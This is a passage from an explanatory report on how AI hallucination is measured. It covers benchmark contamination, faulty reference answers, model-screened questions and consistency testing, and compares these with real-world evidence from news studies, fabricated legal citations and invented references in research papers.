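| Natural Questions | 1% | 32.7% | 29.8% |

Only 52 of the Natural Questions were dirty, so the gap in the last row amounts to one or two questions. The check is good evidence that copied text didn't inflate GPT-3's scores on these datasets, but it can't find a question that appears in the training text in different words. The researchers also noted that the clean questions might happen to be easier, which would hide any inflation. They thought this unlikely because the differences were close to zero on so many tests.

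Another kind of overlap is between a dataset's own training and test questions, and here rewording matters a great deal. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) studied the same three datasets in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*. No question appears word for word in both parts, but when the researchers compared 1,000 test questions from each dataset with similar training questions, 28–34% had a paraphrase there. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" paraphrases the training question "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Between 58% and 72% of the test questions shared an answer with a training question.

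This overlap helps systems fine-tuned on the training questions, such as T5. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly, depending on what the training set contained. The last row is for a program that copies the answer to the most similar training question.

| System and dataset | All questions | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
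| T5, WebQuestions | 44.7 | 82.1 | 44.5 | 22.0 |
| T5, Natural Questions | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| RAG (with search), Natural Questions | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| Copying program, Natural Questions | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

About a third of the test questions in Natural Questions repeated training questions, and they contributed about 25 of T5's 36.6 points. T5 answered only about 17% of the remaining questions correctly. This casts doubt on its apparent lead over GPT-3, which scored 29.9% on the same dataset without fine-tuning, but Lewis and colleagues didn't test GPT-3. Memorised answers also may not explain the whole drop in T5's score. Questions that people ask often are probably easier, and common answers such as countries are rarer among questions with no overlap with the training data.

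Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, looked for a dataset with less repetition between its training and test sets. They took the questions from SQuAD, removed the passages, and found that only about 1% of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training set. BART, a Facebook model much smaller than the largest T5, scored 30.0% on WebQuestions but 1.5% on SQuAD. Of its 609 right answers on WebQuestions, 604 were also answers in the training set. The contrast probably overstates the effect of repetition, because SQuAD's writers were looking at a passage when they wrote their questions, and some questions are hard to interpret without it.

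### Keeping the questions private

Fine-tuning on a dataset's training questions is now rare in factual testing, but any question on the public web can end up in a model's pretraining text. Many testers therefore keep their questions private. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis announced that tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of its general index, a majority for the first time.

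AA-Omniscience v1.1 has a private set and a smaller public one, which Artificial Analysis adjusted so that accuracy and hallucination rates would match those on the private set. When the public set was new, Artificial Analysis compared net scores on the two sets for 86 models. The correlation was 0.991, and the public score was 0.2 points lower on average, so there was no sign that models had an advantage on the public questions. This close agreement is partly a product of the design, and it will be more useful as a baseline for later models. If a later model does much better on the public set than on the private one, its developer has probably trained it on the public questions, deliberately or not.

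Private questions can still leak, because a tester usually has to send them to the developer's computers to get a reply. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial that used a cryptographically secure environment to prevent this. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and was meant to protect both the confidential questions and the model's weights. If this becomes practical for large models, outsiders could test them without either side having to trust the other with its secrets.

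### Faulty reference answers

Wei and colleagues checked SimpleQA and found that about 3% of its questions were faulty. *ListQA* checked 481 of its reference answers against the Wikipedia tables they came from and found faults in 8, or 1.7%. Given the sample size, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 3.2%. Most of the faults came from ambiguous wording. This kind of audit can't detect mistakes in the tables themselves, so the true rate may be higher.

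Reference answers can also go out of date. One question in the Natural Questions dataset is who has scored the most goals in the Premier League, and the reference answer is Alan Shearer. If another player overtakes him, the test will count the new name as wrong.

A 3% fault rate in the reference answers can badly distort a cautious model's score, but it hardly affects a model that is often wrong. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. If 3% of the reference answers were faulty there too, about two of its five wrong answers per hundred questions might be right. Its true hallucination rate would then be closer to 7% than to the published 11%. GPT-4o mini got 90.5% of SimpleQA wrong, and correcting every faulty reference answer would barely change that.

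Fault rates can be much higher when the reference is a list that should be complete. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) examined a test in which models extract facts from documents. It estimates that 15.8% of the extracted facts that counted against GPT-4.1 were supported by the document but missing from the reference list. Counting them as correct would raise the share of GPT-4.1's facts scored as correct from 31% to 42%. However, other language models made these judgments, and no person checked them.

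Auditors often save time by checking only the questions on which a good model disagrees with the reference answer. This finds errors quickly but can't show how common they are. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used model disagreement to look for errors in tests of fact-checking, then corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous examples to a separate set. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, concentrated on questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. It warns that the overall error rate "remains unmeasured". The method also favours the system used to find the errors, because correcting a question on which it scored zero can only raise its score, and auditors never review the questions on which it matched a wrong reference answer.

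### Questions chosen because models failed them

Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam. Its builders tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains that this is why the first scores were so low. GPT-4o got 2.7%, at a time when chatbots scored above 90% on popular tests. That score was low partly because of how the questions were chosen, so it doesn't estimate how much GPT-4o knew about the exam's subjects.

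This kind of screening can also give equally good models different scores. Suppose two models each know the answers to a quarter of a large pool of questions, and what one knows is unrelated to what the other knows. If the builders discard every question the first model gets right, it will score zero on the rest, while the second will still score 25%. The gap would be smaller in practice, because models tend to know many of the same facts and may answer differently on a second try. But the bias always runs against the models used for screening. It also makes progress look faster than it is, since newer models were not used for screening.

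Screening questions with models from several companies, as Haas and colleagues did for SimpleQA Verified, spreads the disadvantage more evenly. But it still removes the easy questions, so the scores are no better as estimates of everyday error rates.

### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when the best models answer nearly everything correctly. The few remaining errors may then come as much from faulty questions as from the models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the published paper on Humanity's Last Exam, gives saturation as the reason for building a harder test. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from its index because models had saturated it.

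The other option is to remove the easy questions, which lowers every score and widens the gaps between them. Artificial Analysis did this with CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics problems. It left out the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts, and scored models on the other 40. For comparison, the last column of the table shows what each model would have scored on all 70 if it had solved the 30 easier ones.

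| Model | Score on the 40 hard problems | Estimated score on all 70 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 78% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45% | 69% |

Astra leads Opus by 11 points on the hard problems and would lead by 6 on the full set, even though the same number of problems separates them in both cases. Both gaps are correct, so readers need to know which set a reported gap comes from.

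A change in the tests can look like a change in the models. In October 2026, the best open-weight model (one whose weights the developer releases or plans to release) was 12 points behind the leader on the new version of the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 3 points on the previous version. The gap widened because Artificial Analysis had replaced several tests with ones that were harder and partly measured different skills.

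Removing questions that a model answers correctly lowers its accuracy and net score, but not its hallucination rate, which is calculated without correct answers. Artificial Analysis noted that this is why most models' net scores fell when AA-Omniscience moved to version 1.1.

### When the same question gets different answers

A model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, but most published scores come from a single attempt at each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much inconsistency these scores hide. The test, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, has 544 simple prompts, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the prompts come in 136 groups of four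 closely related questions, and that a model gets credit for a group only if it answers all four correctly on repeated attempts.

The top five of the 18 models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. Under the strict rule, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Some smaller models did far worse, and one passed only 18.6% of the groups. But nearly all the models solved almost every group when one success on any attempt was enough, so the failures mostly reflect inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

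An all-or-nothing rule lowers scores through arithmetic alone. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time would answer four questions in a row correctly 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row only 61% of the time. Strict scores therefore don't show how often a model gets a single question wrong. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, makes this mistake when he writes that the best model fails about one in thirteen easy questions. The figure refers to groups of four, and the researchers built each group from a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries.

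The results are also weak evidence about factual recall, because more than half of the prompts include an image and errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. To adapt the test for facts, researchers could ask a model about the same award or birthday many times, in several wordings, and count how often it gave a false answer at least once. That number would matter to a company whose assistant gets the same question from thousands of customers.

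Asking each question more than once also reduces the margin of error. AA-Omniscience v1.1 has 3,000 questions, each asked once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. If the questions are treated as a sample from a larger pool, a model that is right about 65% of the time has a margin of roughly plus or minus 1.7 points. The one-point difference between Claude Fable 5.1's two highest effort settings could therefore be chance. When Artificial Analysis increased the attempts per question from 10 to 25 on a separate test of recall from long documents, the average margin fell from 4.7 points to 2.6 (*Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1*, 2026).

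That index tests whether an open-weight model performs equally well wherever it runs. Companies that host such models may compress the weights or limit the length of replies to save money, and they sometimes introduce bugs. Of 103 hosted versions, 24 scored below Artificial Analysis' own copy of the same model by more than the margin of error. Chance alone would produce only a few such cases, so two testers can get different results from nominally the same model. The index covers tool use, scientific reasoning and long documents, and doesn't measure how much hosting affects fabrication.

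### Other languages and regions

AA-Omniscience is in English and relies heavily on American and British sources, so a good score is weak evidence about how a model will answer a question in Chinese or Arabic, or one about a local court in another country.

In *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues tested 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese. They measured factual hallucination and what they call faithful hallucination, where a reply departs from its context. Two versions of GPT-5 came first and second, with Claude 4 Opus models close behind. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro models did best among the Chinese models but were well behind the leaders, so developing a model in China did not guarantee better results in Chinese. Most models were worse at controlling factual hallucination than faithful hallucination.

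GPT-5's first place is surprising, since it finished behind Claude 4.1 Opus on AA-Omniscience. The two tests differed in language, questions and scoring, any of which may have made a difference, so the ranking doesn't show whether any model fabricates more in Chinese than in English. To find out, testers would need to ask the same questions in both languages and count abstentions separately. Global-MMLU-Lite, a multilingual version of MMLU that Artificial Analysis also runs, allows comparisons between languages, but its questions are multiple-choice, so it can't show how often a model invents an answer when it could have declined.

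### What to check before comparing two figures

- **Test:** Do both figures come from the same version, with the same questions in the same language?
- **Measure:** Do both use the same formula, and does it treat abstentions the same way?
- **Set-up:** Did both models get the same instructions and tools, and who hosted them?
- **Exposure:** Were the questions public before either model's training ended?
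- **Selection:** Did the builders use either model, or a close relative, to choose the questions?
- **Size of the gap:** Is it larger than the margin of error and the share of faulty reference answers?

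## Do the tests match what happens in real use?

The tests match real use only loosely. Closed-book tests ask unusually hard questions and turn search off, so their error rates are higher than most users would see. But they also leave out errors that people run into, such as outdated answers or claims attributed to real sources that don't contain them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that AI labs study hallucination in controlled settings and that researchers know less about how common it is in deployed systems. Evidence from outside the lab comes mainly from journalists and fact checkers, invented citations in court filings and research papers, and a few measurements by developers.

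### Questions about the news

In December 2024, forty-five BBC journalists rated the answers that ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity gave to 100 news questions. They found significant issues in 51% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then worked with the BBC on a larger study of the same four assistants. In that study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages.

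This time the journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the replies. The most common problem was sourcing, according to the EBU and BBC. Significant sourcing issues appeared in 31% of all replies and 72% of Gemini's, but in fewer than 25% for each of the other three assistants. Overall, 76% of Gemini's replies had a significant issue of some kind, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. If each assistant supplied about a quarter of the replies, the other three averaged about 35%.

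None of these figures is a rate of fabrication. A reply can state a fact correctly and still count as a failure because it credits the wrong broadcaster. The closest figure is the 20% of replies with major accuracy problems, which include outdated details as well as invented ones. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reports that one assistant named Olaf Scholz as chancellor after Friedrich Merz had taken office. SimpleQA doesn't test for this kind of error, since its answers don't change.

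The fall from 51% to 45% is weak evidence of progress, because the second round added new languages and broadcasters. In its press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

### The same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, already tests chatbots repeatedly. For its first report, published in October 2026, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They marked the replies to 22 questions by hand, using prepared answers and five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on contested subjects. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

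Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* takes its title from answers that changed from one day to the next. Someone who asks once can't tell whether they got the right answer, and a benchmark that tests each question once can't show whether the answer would change. Full Fact summarises the results in words instead of a single error rate. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers gave old figures or policies as current, several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and one model's answer became incoherent.

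In an earlier trial in 2026, chatbots made dozens of major errors when Full Fact had them assess false claims, according to the group's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. Fact checkers pick subjects on which a wrong answer would do harm, so neither exercise shows how often a typical user gets a wrong answer.

The Open Data Institute tested models on questions that people in the UK ask about public services, and found that quality varied widely between answers. Giving models examples to follow made their answers shorter and less accurate, with more information that the government's website didn't support. A short answer about Capital Gains Tax, for example, can easily leave out something important. This finding doesn't conflict with GPT-3's gains from examples, which depended largely on the format of its answers.

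### Invented cases in court

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief containing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge questioned them, they submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and attached one of the fakes to his opinion as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then briefly included the full text of that fake as if it were a real case, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts.

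Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, usually citations. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was only alleged. The list had about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

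Some published versions of the count are wrong. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives 1,598 US cases by June 2026, but UNC Law Library found only 1,058 US cases on the list at the start of that month. The figure of 1,598 was probably a worldwide total, since *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives 1,545 cases worldwide on 4 June.

Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, analysed the list in October. Of 1,492 US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. Most of the 587 don't record which AI tool was used, so they can't be used to compare models.

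The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. If the fall is real, it is impressive, because lawyers are using AI more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

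Part of the fall may come from delays in adding cases, though. Subtracting the four quarterly figures from 2,334 leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the list had only about 712 at the end of 2025. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, Charlotin has since added more than 230 older cases, and the figures for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

These counts show that invented cases reach judges and that people are penalized for them. Researchers can't calculate an error rate from them, because nobody knows how many filings drew on AI or how many fakes went unnoticed. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. To get a rate, researchers have to choose the questions and mark every reply. Magesh and colleagues did this in a 2025 study, cited by UNC Law Library, of legal research tools that search real case law. They found hallucination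 rates of 17% to 33%.

### Invented references in research papers

For scientific papers, anyone can at least count the total number of references, which is the denominator needed for a fabrication rate. Two large audits appeared in May 2026. In a letter in *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues used AI to separate fabricated references from badly formatted ones. Zhao and colleagues measured how many titles they could not find in scholarly databases or on Google Scholar, and attributed any rise above the level before ChatGPT to language models, without trying to classify individual references.

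| | *Lancet* audit | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.47 million, biomedical | 2.5 million, from four archives |
| References | 97.1 million | 111 million |
| Fabricated references | 4,046 from January 2023 to February 2026 | An estimated 146,932 in 2025 alone |
| Share of references in biomedical papers | About 0.015% in early 2026 | 0.27% in August 2025 |

The *Lancet* totals come from The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. The 0.015% is a rough figure from dividing the rate of 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers by the average of about 39 references per paper. The 56.9 rate is from 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview with Topaz.

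Both percentages in the last row concern papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, but one is nearly twenty times the other. The *Lancet* figure is probably much too low. According to *Practical Neurology*, the audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, which an invented paper may well lack, and the team didn't estimate how many fabrications it missed. Zhao and colleagues also consider their figure a lower bound, but they assume that nothing else made references harder to trace after 2022.

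The audits agree that fabricated references are becoming more common. In the *Lancet* data, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Even among specialists in language models, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe's *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at the main language-technology conferences of 2024 and 2025. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% to 2.59% in a year, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

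Even a perfect audit wouldn't give a model's error rate, because authors find most references themselves and remove some of the bad ones. Suppose 0.27% of all references are invented. That result fits equally well if models invent 20% of the references they supply and authors copied about 1.4% of their references from a model without checking, or if models invent 2% and authors copied 13.5%.

Published papers also reflect older models. Topaz told 林 that a biomedical paper usually takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, and models have improved quickly. In 2023, 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) tested the same prompts on recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented citations, although some models still do. The HalluHard results suggest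 that this may not hold for obscure subjects.

A commentary retracted in July 2026 from *PNAS*, a leading journal, shows how invented references get into print. According to 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, two researchers had the PubMed numbers of the articles they wanted to cite, asked Copilot to turn these into formatted references, and didn't check the result. Most of the dozen or so references in their commentary could not be found in public databases. Unless the assistant looks up each number, this seemingly clerical request is a closed-book question about an obscure fact.

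### What developers measure

Developers, unlike outsiders, can sample the questions that people really ask. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 gives error rates on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, with web search available. A grader model with web access listed the factual claims in each reply and checked them for errors. The table compares the results for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and its predecessor, o3, with their results on the closed-book FACTS test.

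| What was counted | Out of | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, closed-book FACTS | Questions | 41% | 31% |
| Replies with at least one major factual error, ChatGPT prompts | Replies | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| Claims with a major or minor error, ChatGPT prompts | Claims | 12.7% | 4.5% |

The closed-book figure is more than six times the share of replies with a major error for GPT-5, but less than twice that share for o3. So no fixed rule converts a closed-book result into an error rate in use, and the FACTS test was a poor guide to how much better GPT-5 would do in conversation.

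The conversation figures are less exact than they look. People who checked the grader's claims agreed with it on only 75% of them, though OpenAI judged that the grader was usually right in the disputed cases. OpenAI also chose the prompts and evaluated its own model, and outsiders can't repeat the test without access to private conversations. Still, this is the most direct evidence here about ordinary use, because it measures an error rate in a realistic sample.

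### Why the gap runs both ways

Real use is easier than a closed-book test in some ways, because people often ask about well-documented subjects and assistants can search. It is harder in others, because people leave out details, ask about rules that changed last month or that differ between Scotland and England, and request long replies with many claims, any of which may be false. They also rarely tell the model to answer only when confident, an instruction included in AA-Omniscience.

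Test questions also don't usually include the consequences of a wrong answer. A request for court cases about injured airline passengers could come from a curious student or from a lawyer with a deadline. An invented case may only briefly annoy the student, but it could be expensive for the lawyer. Among the US entries for lawyers on Charlotin's list that record a sum of money, the median is $3,000, by Vaquill AI's count, and the largest is more than $110,000.

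A low error rate can also mean many errors when a system is widely used. Google says that its AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results, have 2.5 billion users a month. If each of them read one factual summary a month and 1% were wrong, that would be 25 million wrong summaries a month.

The harm fabricated answers do depends on whether people check them. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems, partly "because they overlook cues signalling errors" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*). Professional checks also miss many fabrications. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained untraceable references, and 85% of the invented references had survived editing and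 peer review.

Topaz started the *Lancet* audit after a similar experience. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked every citation because he knew such tools invent references, but the journal's editor still found one that didn't exist.
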